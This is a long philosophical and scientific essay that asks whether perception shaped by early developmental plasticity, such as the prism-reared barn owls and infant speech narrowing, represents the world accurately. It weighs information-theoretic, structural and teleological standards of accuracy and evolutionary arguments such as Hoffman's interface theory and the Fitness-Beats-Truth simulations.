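# Does perception shaped by early development track the truth of the world? Plasticity, embodiment and learned representation

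## The question and what it means to track the world

Many animals begin life with brains that are still developing, and what they see, hear and touch while young changes the connections between their neurons. Some of these changes last for life. People disagree about whether this early shaping makes perception a good guide to the world or only to what the animal needs.

The barn owl, a well-studied case, relies on hearing to feed and judges the horizontal direction of a sound mainly from the small difference between its arrival times at the two ears. Eric Knudsen and his colleagues fitted young owls with prisms that displaced everything they saw by 23 degrees to the right. King (2008) reports in *Visual influences on auditory spatial learning* that the owls' head turns towards things they could see went off target at once, while their turns towards sounds stayed accurate. After 42 days,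 the turns towards sounds had also shifted to match the displaced view. Neurons in the midbrain had come to respond to sounds from a different direction, and the connections there had changed. When the experimenters removed the prisms, the owls' responses to sights were normal again, but for several weeks they still turned to the wrong place when they heard something.

*Brain Development, V*, a short summary of this work, reports that owls lose the ability to adapt to prisms between 70 and 200 days of age, with caged birds losing it earliest and birds with room to fly latest. Aviary owls reared with prisms can recover normal hearing at any age once the prisms come off, possibly because the pathways for normal localisation are already nearly complete at birth.

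An optimist about perception will point out how directly the world shaped the owl's brain. The young bird had no theory about where sounds came from, and no stake in it. The pattern of light and sound it received set its brain's wiring. If so little comes between the world and what a young brain learns, then what it learns should mostly reflect the world.

A pessimist will reply that the owl's body determined what reached its brain. The spacing of its ears set the differences in when a sound reached each ear, its movements and the prisms in front of its eyes determined what it saw, and the circuit exists because owls that caught their prey left more offspring. A brain tuned this way may suit the body without representing the world accurately. The prism-reared owl, for example, promptly turns toward a place where there is no sound.

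Both arguments are reconstructions. Different philosophers and neuroscientists hold different premises, and few accept all the premises of either argument. Judging either one requires knowing what kind of learning it involves, what "little stands between" could mean, and, most importantly, what it would take for an inner state to represent the world correctly.

### Plasticity, critical periods and the body

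Developmental plasticity is the capacity of a growing nervous system to change lastingly in response to activity and experience. Neuroscientists often divide it by the kind of experience involved. Frankenhuis and Walasek (2019) set out this division and then qualify it in *Modeling the evolution of sensitive periods*. Experience-expectant plasticity responds to experiences that every member of the species will have, such as seeing basic patterns of light, while experience-dependent plasticity responds to experiences particular to one individual, such as learning the layout of its surroundings or, in a human, a particular vocabulary.

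Much in nature falls between the two. In many reptiles the temperature of the nest determines sex, and in many crustaceans chemicals from predators trigger the growth of armour. Every member of such a species is prepared for several possible environments but meets only one of them. The owl's hearing is also a mixed case. Every owl sees and hears the same objects, but the exact arrival-time difference for a given direction depends on the size of that owl's head. The learning mechanism has a built-in assumption that sight is right about where things are, and the owl learns from experience which time difference goes with which direction. Prisms make that assumption false, so the mechanism produces an error even though it is working normally.

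The owl's window for adapting to prisms is an example of a critical period, a limited time in development when experience has a strong effect that is hard to undo later. Human speech perception offers a parallel. *A Mechanistic Approach to Cross-Domain Perceptual Narrowing* recounts an experiment by Werker and Tees in which English-learning infants of 6 to 8 months could tell apart two Hindi consonants as well as adult Hindi speakers could, but those of 10 to 12 months could not. *An exploratory fNIRS study on directional asymmetry in segmental discrimination* notes in its review of earlier work that, over the same months, American infants get markedly better at telling "la" from "ra", while Japanese infants, whose language does not use the contrast, continue to find it very hard. The older English-learning infants no longer hear a difference that really is there in the sound, but they have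 become better at hearing the differences that matter in the language around them.

Researchers define critical and sensitive periods differently. Gorzek and Trachtenberg (2025), in *A Critical Look at Critical Periods*, call a period "critical" only if its effects are permanent, and "sensitive" if experience has heightened but reversible effects. Frankenhuis and Walasek define a sensitive period more loosely, as any stage of life in which an experience shapes a trait more than it would at another stage. *Shifting Developmental Trajectories During Critical Periods of Brain Formation* reports that scientists have not yet agreed on the boundary. Permanence matters most for the question of accuracy. Gorzek and Trachtenberg argue that a fixed early stage of processing keeps perception consistent for life, because everything later builds on it, but that if the input is poor during the period,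 the circuit stays poor. The damage may show only later. Children who lacked sight in infancy because of cataracts can have trouble with abilities that normally emerge years afterwards. *A Sensitive Period for Automaticity Rather than Ability* notes that these delayed problems are usually called "sleeper effects".

Embodiment is the dependence of perception and thought on the form, movement and needs of a particular body. Hearing, for example, depends on the body's form because the cues to a sound's direction come from the way sound waves meet the head and outer ears. These cues change as a child grows and differ from one adult to the next. King concludes that listeners have to learn to localise sounds with their own ears, citing evidence that people localise simulated sounds over headphones more accurately when the simulation uses measurements from their own ears than when it uses someone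 else's. Vision can guide this learning, but blind people can also localise sounds accurately, in some cases better than sighted people. King mentions one proposal that listeners can build up a stable picture of auditory space from the way sounds change as they move.

Gorzek and Trachtenberg hold that the cortex combines simple visual features into representations that support affordances, the actions a thing makes possible for a particular organism. For example, a low branch is a perch for an owl but an obstacle for a deer. On their account, these representations serve to keep the animal alive, as does the rest of the nervous system.

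### What "mediated" can mean

The optimist's phrase "little stands between" conflates several ideas, and the argument is quite different depending on which one we mean.

Mediation might refer to the number of causal steps between a thing and the state that represents it. Hearing is then heavily mediated. A touch on the skin activates receptors at that spot, and light from a given direction falls on a particular part of the retina, but the inner ear has no such layout for space, so the brain has to compute a sound's direction from several cues, each ambiguous on its own. Yet people and owls localise sounds well. A long series of steps can preserve most of the information about the source, though it cannot add any, if each step varies reliably with the one before. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of trustworthiness.

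Mediation can also mean the influence of beliefs, goals, concepts and language on what someone learns from a stimulus. Recognising an object as an X-ray machine takes knowledge that no infant has, and a false belief could lead an adult to mistake another object for one. The optimist's strongest argument is that infants have few beliefs to interfere in this way.

Some structure is inherited rather than learned. Frankenhuis and Walasek explain that in evolutionary models an organism starts life with a "prior", an expectation about its environment that it need not know it has. If a lineage has lived among predators for long enough, its members may develop defences by default and go without them only if they get strong evidence that their surroundings are safe. The visual cortex likewise learns within limits that genes and spontaneous activity set before birth. Gorzek and Trachtenberg point out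 that even the spacing of receptor cells restricts which kinds of feature detector can develop.

The argument from early development assumes that beliefs and inherited structure both have little influence on perception. This is plausible for beliefs but not for inherited structure, given the evidence from research on plasticity. An optimist could reply that inherited expectations make perception more accurate because they come from contact with real environments over many generations. But that is a different argument, since it depends on how well those expectations fit the world rather than on their having little influence.

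### Standards of accuracy

A representation here is an inner state that stands for something and can be accurate or inaccurate about it. A perception is veridical when it is accurate about the world. A state tracks a feature of the world when it varies with that feature reliably enough to serve as a guide to it. These definitions leave open how to measure success, and writers in this area use at least four standards, often without saying which.

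The simplest sense of tracking is reliable correlation, measured by the probability of a state of the world given that the representation has occurred, or P(W | R). Suppose a neuron in an owl fires for 90 per cent of the rustles that mice make and for 10 per cent of those that the wind makes. In a wood where mice make half of all rustles, the probability of a mouse given that the neuron fires is 90 per cent. In a wood where mice make one rustle in twenty, it falls to about 32 per cent, because most of the firing is then due to wind. Reliability in this sense depends on both the owl and its surroundings, so a brain that develops in one environment and acts in another can lose it without any fault in its wiring. Frankenhuis and Walasek instead define a cue's reliability as how much more likely the cue is in one state of the world than in another. By their definition, the neuron's reliability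 is nine to one in both woods.

Mutual information is a more general measure. It is the amount by which knowing the representation reduces uncertainty about the world: I(W; R) = H(W) − H(W | R), where H(W) is the uncertainty before the representation is known and H(W | R) is the average uncertainty that remains afterward. If an animal meets four kinds of object (berries, pebbles, beetles and twigs) equally often, the uncertainty about which comes next is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If each kind always produces a different inner state, knowing the state removes all the uncertainty, so the states carry the full 2 bits.

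If two of the wires are crossed, pebbles always produce the beetle state and beetles always produce the pebble state. The animal then misrepresents half of what it meets, but the states still carry 2 bits, because an observer who knew about the crossing could identify the object from the state every time. If those two wires are instead loose, pebbles and beetles each produce either of the two states half the time. Those states occur on half of all occasions and leave 1 bit of uncertainty when they do, so the average uncertainty is half a bit and the states carry 1.5 bits.

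| Arrangement | Information about the object | Occasions on which the state is accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Each object produces its own state | 2 bits | 100% |
| Pebble and beetle states always swapped | 2 bits | 50% |
| Pebble and beetle states confused at random | 1.5 bits | 75% |

The swapped animal has more information but less accuracy than the muddled one. So even a well-established finding that a brain region carries a great deal of information about a stimulus does not show that the animal perceives the stimulus as it is. Correlation does not show this either. In the swapped animal, the probability of a pebble given the beetle state is 1, so the beetle state correlates perfectly with the wrong object.

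### Structural correspondence

A third yardstick is structural correspondence, a match between the relations among representations and the relations among the things represented. It doesn't assess whether a single representation matches a single thing. Structural correspondence is what makes a map good, and the philosopher Paul Churchland relies on it in his account of learning as the making of neural maps.

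Edelman (2014), in *Varieties of perceptual truth and their possible evolutionary roots*, gives one of the clearer accounts of what it means for perception to track the world. Replying to Hoffman, Singh and Prakash, who argue that natural selection tunes perception to fitness and not to truth, he concedes that nothing in the brain resembles a car and that it makes no sense to ask whether the taste of a molecule is a true likeness of it. First-order resemblance, between a percept and its object, is therefore a hopeless standard. But there can be a second-order isomorphism, a term from Shepard and Chipman (1970), in which the ranking of similarities among representations matches the ranking of similarities among the things represented. If two shades of yellow are more alike than either is to a green, the states for the two yellows should be closer together than either is to the state for green.

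Second-order isomorphism is one of three forms of perceptual truth in his commentary. A more basic form is categorical consistency, which means that members of a class reliably produce the same representation, as when someone recognises a familiar face in changing light. The third form concerns causes. A perceiver who believes that lightning causes thunder is right about the relation, even if they know nothing about what either one is.

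Edelman argues only that any smooth channel from stimulus to representation will preserve similarity within a small region. Similarity is not preserved for things that are very unlike, such as orange and blue, and the distance between two representations depends partly on the perceiver's needs. The local claim holds for one dimension, such as pitch, because a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short stretch. It needs qualifying for several dimensions, because a channel that stretches one dimension much more than another can reverse which of two stimuli is more similar to a third.

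This standard detects some errors that mutual information does not. Suppose that sounds at 0, 10, 20 and 30 degrees produce four states arranged in a row, in the same order. Swapping the middle two states makes the similarities wrong, because the state for 10 degrees is then further from the state for 0 degrees than the state for 20 degrees is. Shifting the whole row sideways preserves every relation, and that is roughly what happened to the prism-reared owls. To the extent that the shift was the same for all directions, their hearing kept the spatial relations among sounds but misplaced every sound. Edelman can accept this, since he claims that perception gets relations right, but an owl also needs to know a mouse's actual direction to strike it.

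### Consistent error and the question of content

The discussion so far assumes that there is a "beetle state". But if pebbles always produce that state, we need to explain what makes it about beetles. Unless something does, there is no fact about whether the wires are crossed.

One family of answers holds that a state represents whatever it tracks. In its simplest form, this view leaves no room for error, because whatever triggers the state becomes part of what it means. If a wallaby triggers someone's kangaroo state, the state would mean "kangaroo or wallaby". Defenders therefore pick out privileged conditions that fix the content, so that the state can be mistaken when it is triggered under other conditions. Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan, in different ways, tie content to biological function. On such a teleological account, if food triggered a state in an animal's ancestors and this helped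 them survive and reproduce, the state represents food, and it misrepresents when something else triggers it now. By this fourth yardstick, a representation is accurate when the conditions it has the function of indicating actually hold.

Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, objects that these theories leave almost no room for consistent error. She borrows a distinction from testing, where a test is reliable if it gives much the same result each time and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A reliable test can therefore be invalid. By her definition, a mental state reliably misrepresents when it presents objects as having a property that most or all of them lack, and the same mistake recurs in the same kinds of circumstances. Reliable misrepresentation differs from hallucination, which does not depend reliably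 on the stimulus, and from ordinary illusion, which is a side effect in a system that mostly gets things right.

Colour is her main example. Perhaps nothing in the world has the property that red things seem to have, and surfaces merely reflect light in different ways. Colour experience would then always be wrong but still very useful, since a driver who always misrepresents her car as red can find it in a car park by looking for red. Taste might work similarly. Sweetness may not be a property of sugar, or bitterness a property of poisons, but an animal that tastes them differently will eat the sugar and spit out the poison. Consistent experiences are enough for recognising a thing again and telling it from others, and much of survival depends on those two tasks.

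The teleological theory has trouble allowing for consistent error. If a consistently mistaken state is useful now, it was probably useful to the organism's ancestors for the same reason. But the theory says a state represents what it usefully tracked in those ancestors, so this state would not be mistaken after all. The theory can allow for consistent error if the environment has since changed and the state still represents what it tracked before. Mendelovici replies that this error would be unstable, because in later generations the state would come to represent what it now tracks. She makes a related objection to Jerry Fodor's theory, which holds that a state represents the cause on which its other causes depend. She argues that a state can misrepresent reliably only because it is strongly connected to something it does not represent, but Fodor's theory uses the strength of such connections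 to determine what a state represents.

A tracking theorist can accept the result and say that red just is a way of reflecting light, in which case colour experience is accurate. Mendelovici anticipates this reply and objects that a theory of representation ought not to settle whether objects have colours. She does not try to show in this paper that any consistent error exists, so her argument falls short of proving that perception is mistaken, but it bears on both sides of the present debate. If content comes from useful tracking, then circuits that experience has tuned to work well will be mostly accurate, almost by definition. If content comes from elsewhere, evidence about tracking or usefulness cannot show that the content is true without a further premise. The optimist has to choose between these accounts, and so does the pessimist, who cannot define content by what serves the body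 and also complain that such content misrepresents the world.

### Whether perception is supposed to be accurate

Most philosophers who think that perceptual states are representations also think that these states have accuracy conditions by nature. Tyler Burge has defended this view more fully than anyone. In *Entitlement* (2020), he holds that every perceptual state has the representational function of being accurate. He says "accurate" because he reserves "true" for beliefs and other states with propositional content, which he thinks perceptions lack.

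Burge argues that accuracy is a special function of perception, not a biological one. He starts from the premise that an inaccurate perception necessarily fails in some respect. It need not fail practically, because an inaccurate perception can be useful and an accurate one harmful, so the function at which it fails is not practical. All biological functions are practical, since they contribute to living long enough to reproduce, so this function is not biological. The argument will not persuade someone who thinks a useful but inaccurate perception has not failed at anything. Burge thinks we grasp that inaccuracy is a failure by understanding what a perceptual state is.

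Burge builds an account of warrant on this base. Epistemic warrant is whatever makes a belief good in the way that contributes to knowledge. Warrant through reasons is justification, and warrant without reasons is entitlement, the main kind that supports beliefs formed directly from perception. Entitlement requires a competence that tends to lead to true beliefs and does so non-accidentally. A basic entitlement is enough for knowledge when the belief is true and nothing undermines it. By contrast, someone who knows that nine-tenths of the balls in a draw are red has warrant for believing that the first ball will be red, but may not know it even if it is. Burge's account suits the optimist because it does not require perceivers to be able to defend what they perceive, and a developmental history might well be what makes the competence non-accidental. But the optimist still has to show that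 the competence does lead to truth.

If biology alone cannot give a sensory system the function of being accurate, we need some other way to find out that it has that function. In earlier work, Burge appealed to the perceptual constancies, the processes by which something seems to keep its size, shape or colour while its effect on the eye changes. He took them to be capacities for separating what belongs to the world from what is merely happening to the perceiver. In *Perception, Representation, Realism and Function*, Springle (2019) doubts this, drawing on Gary Hatfield's review of experiments in which people judged size and shape. When people were asked how things looked, without correcting for what they knew, their answers often fell short of full constancy, even in good viewing conditions. When asked for the real size, they came closer to full constancy or overshot it, which suggests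 that judgement affected their answers. In 1902 Franz Hillebrand found that cords on a table look parallel to a viewer only when they spread apart with distance, so visual space seems to shrink with depth.

This evidence is less damaging than it first appears. A system can have the function of being accurate and still regularly fall somewhat short. Uniform shrinkage with distance also preserves many relations, so Edelman's standard might still be largely met, and the shrinkage could even be a modest real case of what Mendelovici describes. But Springle is challenging Burge's inference that perception has this special function because the constancies deliver the objective properties of things. If they do not quite deliver those properties, the evidence for that function is weaker.

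Springle's doubts draw on an older one from Kathleen Akins. Akins argued that our sense of heat and cold registers how the body is being affected rather than measuring temperature as a thermometer does, so it systematically exaggerates some changes. She calls such systems "narcissistic". Burge named Akins's work as a major impetus for his own. Springle concludes that perceptual states may have conditions of appropriateness instead of conditions of accuracy, meaning that they succeed when they prepare the animal to act suitably. If Springle is right, it may make little sense to ask whether an infant's perceptions are true.

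### Truth relative to a body

That may concede too much, because a representation can be relative to a body and still be accurate or inaccurate in the ordinary sense. "The sound is 20 degrees to the left of my head" is true or false even though it mentions a head. "Safe for me to eat" is relative to a digestive system, and an animal that gets it wrong may die. Even a sense of heat that exaggerates could be accurate about how fast the skin is losing warmth, and inaccurate only if taken as a measure of temperature.

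The body-relative reading does not supply a way to decide which reading is correct. While the prism-reared owl still wears its prisms, its auditory state is wrong by about 23 degrees if it represents the direction of the sound from the head. The same state is right if it represents which way to turn to bring the source into the centre of view, since the displaced turn is the one that lets the owl see the source through the glass. The wiring and the behaviour are the same on both readings. After the experimenters remove the prisms, the state is wrong on either reading for a few weeks.

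So a state can still be false on the body-relative reading, but it can more easily be true, and a patient enough interpreter might find some relation to the body that almost any state represents correctly. The disputes over selection, wiring and bodily action depend on whether a representation that is relative to a body can still be true, and on what, other than its success, determines what it is true of.

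## Whether natural selection favours accurate perception, and what lifetime learning changes

A young owl learns to localise sounds, but it inherits the means of learning. Natural selection shaped the circuits that change, the signals that change them and the age at which they stop changing, by favouring owls that left more offspring. Anyone who trusts perception because experience formed it therefore has to explain why a learning system that evolved this way should produce accurate representations and not just ones that help an animal reproduce.

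### Plantinga's argument

The philosopher Alvin Plantinga raises the worry about belief in *Evolution versus Naturalism*. He holds that if naturalism (the view that there is no God or anything like God) is true and we evolved in the way current theory describes, our cognitive faculties are unlikely to produce mostly true beliefs. If he is right, someone who accepts both naturalism and this account of evolution has a reason to doubt all their beliefs, including those two.

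Plantinga reasons that selection acts on behaviour, so the truth of a belief can matter only through the belief's effect on behaviour. He imagines creatures much like us and considers four possibilities. Their beliefs might not cause their behaviour at all. Their beliefs might cause it through their neural properties, with their content making no difference. The content might affect behaviour in ways that harm the creatures. In each of these three cases, he thinks it unlikely that selection would make the beliefs mostly true. The fourth possibility, which he takes to be common sense, is that the content of beliefs affects behaviour and helps the creatures survive. Even then, he argues, an action comes from a belief together with a desire, and many false beliefs would produce the same action if the desires were suitably odd. For example, a prehistoric man called Paul might run from a tiger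 because he wants to pet it and believes that running away is the best way to do so.

Such pairings are easiest to invent for one action at a time. If Paul believes that running away is the way to pet any animal, he will never tame a dog. If he believes it only of tigers, he needs another lucky error for snakes and another for cliffs. Plantinga could answer that some large system of false beliefs might still lead to the right action every time, but we can describe such a system without knowing how likely selection is to produce one. To judge that, we need a model in which accurate and inaccurate creatures compete.

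### Interface theory and its simulations

Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, has built such models for perception with Manish Singh, Chetan Prakash and others. Their interface theory holds that perception works like a computer desktop. A document's icon may be blue and rectangular, but the stored document is neither, and the icon is useful because it spares the user the details. In their view, even space, time and physical objects are part of the interface. They cite male jewel beetles, which ignored females and swarmed over discarded beer bottles because the bottles were brown, glossy and dimpled like a female's wing-cases.

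The theory treats perception as a mapping from a set W of world states to a set X of percepts, and classifies perceptual strategies by how much of the structure of W the mapping preserves. With a naive realist strategy, the percepts are themselves part of the world. A critical realist strategy comes close to meeting Edelman's second-order standard. For example, a brighter percept might always mean more food. An interface strategy need not preserve any relation in the world.

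*Evolutionary Dynamics and Accurate Perception. Critical Realism as an Empirically Testable Hypothesis* (Angelucci, Fano and colleagues, 2021) describes the games that Mark, Marion and Hoffman published in 2010. Animals choose among three territories, each holding between 1 and 100 units of a resource. In one game the payoff is proportional to the amount. A realist sees the exact amount, but each bit of information reduces its payoff, and it chooses late because looking takes time. A rival that sees only whether the amount is above or below a threshold drives the realist to extinction. The rival's two percepts also keep the true order of the amounts, so the realist loses because of the payoff and time it gives up to see more detail.

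In a later game, which bears more directly on truth, the payoff is highest at 50 units and falls on both sides. A critical realist uses its three percepts for low, medium and high amounts. An interface animal also has three, but it groups amounts by payoff, so one percept covers the best amounts in the middle and another covers both extremes. If information requires a reasonable amount of energy, most starting mixtures of the strategies move towards a population of interface animals.

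A smaller game shows why. Suppose a resource comes in four equally likely amounts, numbered 1 to 4, with payoffs of 0, 3, 3 and 0. An agent has two percepts and always chooses between two sites, one for each percept. It takes the site whose percept has the higher average payoff. If its percepts group the amounts by payoff, one covers amounts 2 and 3 and the other covers 1 and 4, so the agent gets 3 every time. If they group the amounts by quantity, one covers 1 and 2 and the other covers 3 and 4. Each percept then has a payoff of 3 half the time and 0 half the time, so the agent gets 1.5 on average whichever site it takes.

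So an agent with a limited set of percepts can waste them by keeping the true order when the payoff does not rise or fall steadily with the amount. This depends on the limit, because an agent with a separate percept for each amount would also earn 3.

### What the Fitness-Beats-Truth theorem proves

Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, set out to prove something more general. They compare two kinds of organism that have the same sensory mapping, the same prior expectations about how common each world state is, and the same fitness function f, which gives each world state a payoff. Both organisms know all of these. When either has a sensory state x, it can use Bayes' rule to work out how probable each world state w is:

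P(w | x) = P(x | w) P(w) / P(x).

A "Truth" organism finds the most probable world state for each available sensory state, then chooses the sensory state whose most probable world state has the highest payoff. A "Fitness-only" organism calculates the expected payoff of each sensory state x, F(x) = Σ f(w) P(w | x), by weighting the payoff f(w) of every possible world state w by its probability given x, then chooses the sensory state with the highest total.

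Their worked example has three foods with payoffs of 20, 4 and 3. The richest has a prior probability of 1/7, and the others have 3/7 each. The food worth 4 produces sensation x₁ three-quarters of the time and x₂ otherwise. For the other two foods, these proportions are reversed. The most probable source of x₁ is the food worth 4, and the most probable source of x₂ is the food worth 3, so the Truth organism chooses x₁ and earns 5 on average. The Fitness-only organism chooses x₂, which earns 6.6 on average because it comes from the richest food one time in five.

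According to the theorem, Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth with probability at least (n − 3)/(n − 1) over all possible fitness functions and priors, where n is the number of sensory states. Strict domination means that Fitness-only organisms eventually take over the population. The bound is 78 per cent with ten sensory states and 98 per cent with a hundred. With two or three it is zero or below, so it is uninformative for an agent as simple as the one in the small game.

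A Fitness-only organism chooses the highest expected payoff by definition, so a Truth organism with the same information can at best make the same choice. To estimate how often their choices differ, Prakash and colleagues divide the n ways of agreeing by the n(n − 1)/2 ways of pairing two different sensory states, and subtract the result, 2/(n − 1), from 1. This step is doubtful because it treats the two choices as unrelated, when both depend on the same probabilities and payoffs. If similar world states have similar payoffs, the payoff of the most probable state will often be close to the average, and the two organisms will agree much more often than this calculation implies.

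Even if the bound is right, the theorem is mainly about decisions. The organisms have identical senses, but the winner uses more information about the world, while the loser discards everything except its best guess. Someone who takes an umbrella because there is a 40 per cent chance of rain is no less accurate than someone who concludes that it will probably stay dry and leaves the umbrella at home. The Fitness-only organism in the proof succeeds by making an inference about an objective world, even though Prakash and colleagues take the result to support their view that perception is not such an inference.

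In *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, Prakash, Fields and colleagues (2020) argue that selection can favour percepts that preserve some structure in the world only if the payoffs preserve it too. This argument does not depend on how organisms reason. They then count the payoff functions that preserve a given structure. With n world states and m payoff values, there are mⁿ possible functions, from which they exclude the (m − 1)ⁿ that never reach the highest payoff. As n grows, the share of the remaining functions that preserves the order of the world states falls to zero. With ten states and ten payoff values, only about one in 67,000 of these functions rises or falls steadily. They prove similar results for rearrangements, for rotations and for the structure that lets us assign probabilities to events.

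The argument is weak because it counts every payoff function equally. Nearly all of these functions are jagged, so that a little more salt would turn a benefit into a harm and a little more again would turn it back. The examples that Prakash and colleagues give from biology, such as oxygen and blood glucose, are smooth humps. Prakash and colleagues defend equal counting as the standard unbiased measure and ask anyone who prefers another to show why natural selection requires it. Body chemistry seems a good enough reason, since similar amounts of a substance usually have similar effects. They also argue that a payoff function that nearly preserves the world's order will nearly preserve countless structures that are not in the world. That is a fair point about a single payoff function, but most animals have many needs and so more than one payoff function.

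### Changing needs and changing environments

Suppose the agent in the small game sometimes needs a large amount of the resource, with payoffs of 0, 0, 3 and 3, and sometimes a small amount, with payoffs of 3, 3, 0 and 0. It always knows its current need, but its percepts stay the same.

| Payoffs for amounts 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Percepts {2, 3} and {1, 4} | Percepts {1, 2} and {3, 4} |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 3, 3, 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
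| 0, 0, 3, 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 3, 3, 0, 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Average | 2.0 | 2.5 |

Grouping by quantity now does better, although nothing rewards accuracy for its own sake. Averaging the payoffs first would hide this, because the averages for the four amounts are 1, 2, 2 and 1, which suggest the worse arrangement of grouping amount 2 with 3 and amount 1 with 4. An animal eats or flees according to its need at the time, so an amount's average payoff is little use to it.

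The result depends on several choices. If the need for a middling amount arises more than half the time, grouping by payoff wins again. If the percepts could change with each need, the agent would earn 3 every time without having a single stable representation of quantity. If the added needs instead had payoffs of 0, 3, 0, 3 and 3, 0, 3, 0, grouping by quantity would earn only 1.5 on average, while grouping 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 would earn 2.5. Having several needs favours whatever grouping those needs have most in common, which will follow the true order if payoffs tend to vary smoothly with quantity.

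Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, tested this idea on a larger scale. Their agents saw each of eleven amounts of a resource as one of two colours. The researchers counted a mapping from amounts to colours as veridical if all the smaller amounts had one colour and all the larger amounts had the other. Each simulation began with 1,000 agents with random mappings, and about 99 per cent of these mappings were not veridical. Each agent made 100 choices, and agents with higher total payoffs had more offspring, with occasional mutations. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each number of payoff functions.

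With one payoff function, a veridical mapping became the most common in 8 per cent of simulations, which largely reproduces Hoffman's result. The figure rose to 12 per cent with five functions, more than half with 200, and 97 per cent with 2,000. The number of functions mattered less than how different they were. When Berke and colleagues used only two functions that overlapped very little, veridical mappings became the most common in every simulation. When about half the area of the functions overlapped, this happened in 91 per cent of simulations.

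These simulations are good evidence against the claim that selection for fitness always removes accuracy. They are weaker evidence for Berke and colleagues' conclusion that people see the world as it is. Two colours need only preserve the order of one quantity to count as veridical here, and the simulated world already has that order. The payoffs are smooth, and Berke and colleagues expect no advantage for veridical mappings if they are jagged. They also fix each agent's percepts for life, on the controversial view that our goals do not change what we see. And they acknowledge that selection could favour interface percepts in an animal with more dimensions of perception than tasks, because it could devote a dimension to each task. Brains have a great many neurons, so this exception may not be rare.

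Angelucci and colleagues instead imagine a change in the environment, in which a mutation suddenly shrinks the worms that sparrows eat. A sparrow whose percepts reflect only how much a given number of worms used to be worth will keep seeking the same number, while one that can see the worms' size will look for more or bigger ones.

In Angelucci and colleagues' first model, two features of the environment, x = a cos t and y = b cos εt, rise and fall at different rates. The true payoff is x + y − xy/I, where I is a constant. The interface animal always expects the payoff it would have got at time zero, and the critical realist expects x + y. The interface animal is exactly right at the start. Angelucci and colleagues wrongly claim that the realist is closer at every later time. Just after the start, the interface animal's error is still near zero and the realist's is still near ab/I. Over a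 long period, though, the realist is often closer on average. With a = b = 1, I = 10 and rates chosen so that the combined pattern never repeats, the average error is 1.9 for the interface animal and about 0.04 for the realist. The comparison favours the realist because the interface animal never updates its estimate of payoff. An animal that kept learning the current payoff might do well without representing x or y.

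Their second model calculates how much an animal should know. The animal keeps track of K of the N features that may change. In each generation it loses f(1 − K/N)w through changes it does not know about, where f is the number of relevant changes and w is the average harm from each. It also loses Kc/(N − K) by keeping track of features, where c sets the scale of this loss. The total loss is smallest when K = N(1 − √(c/fw)). If c equals w, an animal that faces four relevant changes should track half the features, and one that faces a hundred should track nine-tenths. All information in the model is accurate, so the result supports knowing more in a changeable world but doesn't compare accurate percepts with inaccurate ones. The authors describe this result as only partial.

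All this conflicts with Prakash and colleagues' claim that their theorem covers changing payoffs, because at any moment both organisms face the same fitness function. Their organisms already know that function, whereas a sparrow whose worms have shrunk has to learn it.

### Errors that pay

In *The selective advantage of representing correctly*, Nanay (2023) doubts for other reasons that selection favours accuracy in general. He begins with Stephen Stich's argument that it is often better to be safe than sorry. A mouse that represents a cat whenever anything approaches, even the shadow of a plane, is nearly always wrong, but it may outlive a calmer mouse that waits until it can smell a cat and see whiskers.

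Nanay generalises the argument using Peter Godfrey-Smith's distinction between two kinds of reliability. A system has high Cartesian reliability if its beliefs are usually true, so that Pr(p | belief that p) is high. It has high Jamesian reliability if it seldom misses a truth, so that Pr(belief that p | p) is high. The two trade off against each other. When food is scarce, an animal does best to notice all of it, even if it makes some mistakes, but when poisonous lookalikes are common, it does best to be strict about what it treats as food. Neither kind of reliability is an advantage in every environment, so Nanay concludes that we cannot say in general that selection favours representing correctly.

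However, the jumpy mouse need not be representing anything wrongly. If being caught is a thousand times as bad as running needlessly, the mouse should run whenever the chance of a cat is above one in a thousand. A mouse that accurately represented that small chance would behave the same way. So we can't tell from its running whether it perceives a cat or a small risk of one. That depends on what gives its perceptual state its content.

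Nanay makes an exception for representations that directly guide action, which he calls "pragmatic representations". He argues that selection does favour reliable ways of producing them. To eat an apple, an animal must represent where the apple is in relation to its own body, how wide to open its grip and how much force to use. Often neither direction of error is safe, because a reach fails whether it stops short or goes too far. The properties represented are relative to the animal's body, like the direction an owl needs to strike at a mouse.

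### Anderson's objection and Hoffman's reply

Barton Anderson, who studies visual perception, objects that Hoffman's games let adaptation happen only between generations. Real animals also correct their own condition within their lifetimes, which he argues requires percepts that keep quantity separate from payoff. For example, too little salt and too much are both bad for an animal. If it perceives the two the same way, it can tell that something is wrong but not whether to seek salt or avoid it. Anderson therefore thinks that payoffs that peak at an intermediate quantity are a reason to expect accurate perception, whereas Hoffman takes them to count against it.

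The small game supports his claim if the four amounts are levels of salt in an animal's body, which the animal can raise or lower one step at a time. If its percepts group 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, it can raise the level whenever it perceives "low" and lower it whenever it perceives "high". After one step, the level will always be 2 or 3. If its percepts group 1 with 4, it has to guess at those levels whether to raise or lower the salt.

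Hoffman and his colleagues reply that the animal can try something and notice whether its condition improves. They compare the animal to an agent in reinforcement learning, which can learn from the rewards its actions bring without observing the full state of the world. They add that the value of a food depends on its amino acids, vitamins, minerals and much else. An animal could not track all of these, but it can learn to eat eggs and avoid poison ivy without knowing that vitamins exist.

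This is a good reply if Anderson means that an animal must perceive every quantity that affects it, but it is weaker on how the animal knows whether to raise or lower its salt. If the guessing animal lowers its salt and still feels bad, it should now raise it, which requires remembering what it just tried. In the small game, an animal that has lowered its salt still feels bad only when its salt is too low, so the percept and the memory together carry the information that the percept alone lacked. Hoffman can still say that the percept itself need not track quantity, but Anderson can reply that something in the animal must.

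Hoffman and his colleagues answer the point about time scale by saying that they know of no theorem showing that short-term learning must yield truth while selection yields only usefulness. They also know of no evidence that payoffs shape learning less than they shape evolution. They give the example of megapodes, birds that can live independently from the day they hatch. A megapode chick uses the perceptual systems it was born with to keep itself in balance.

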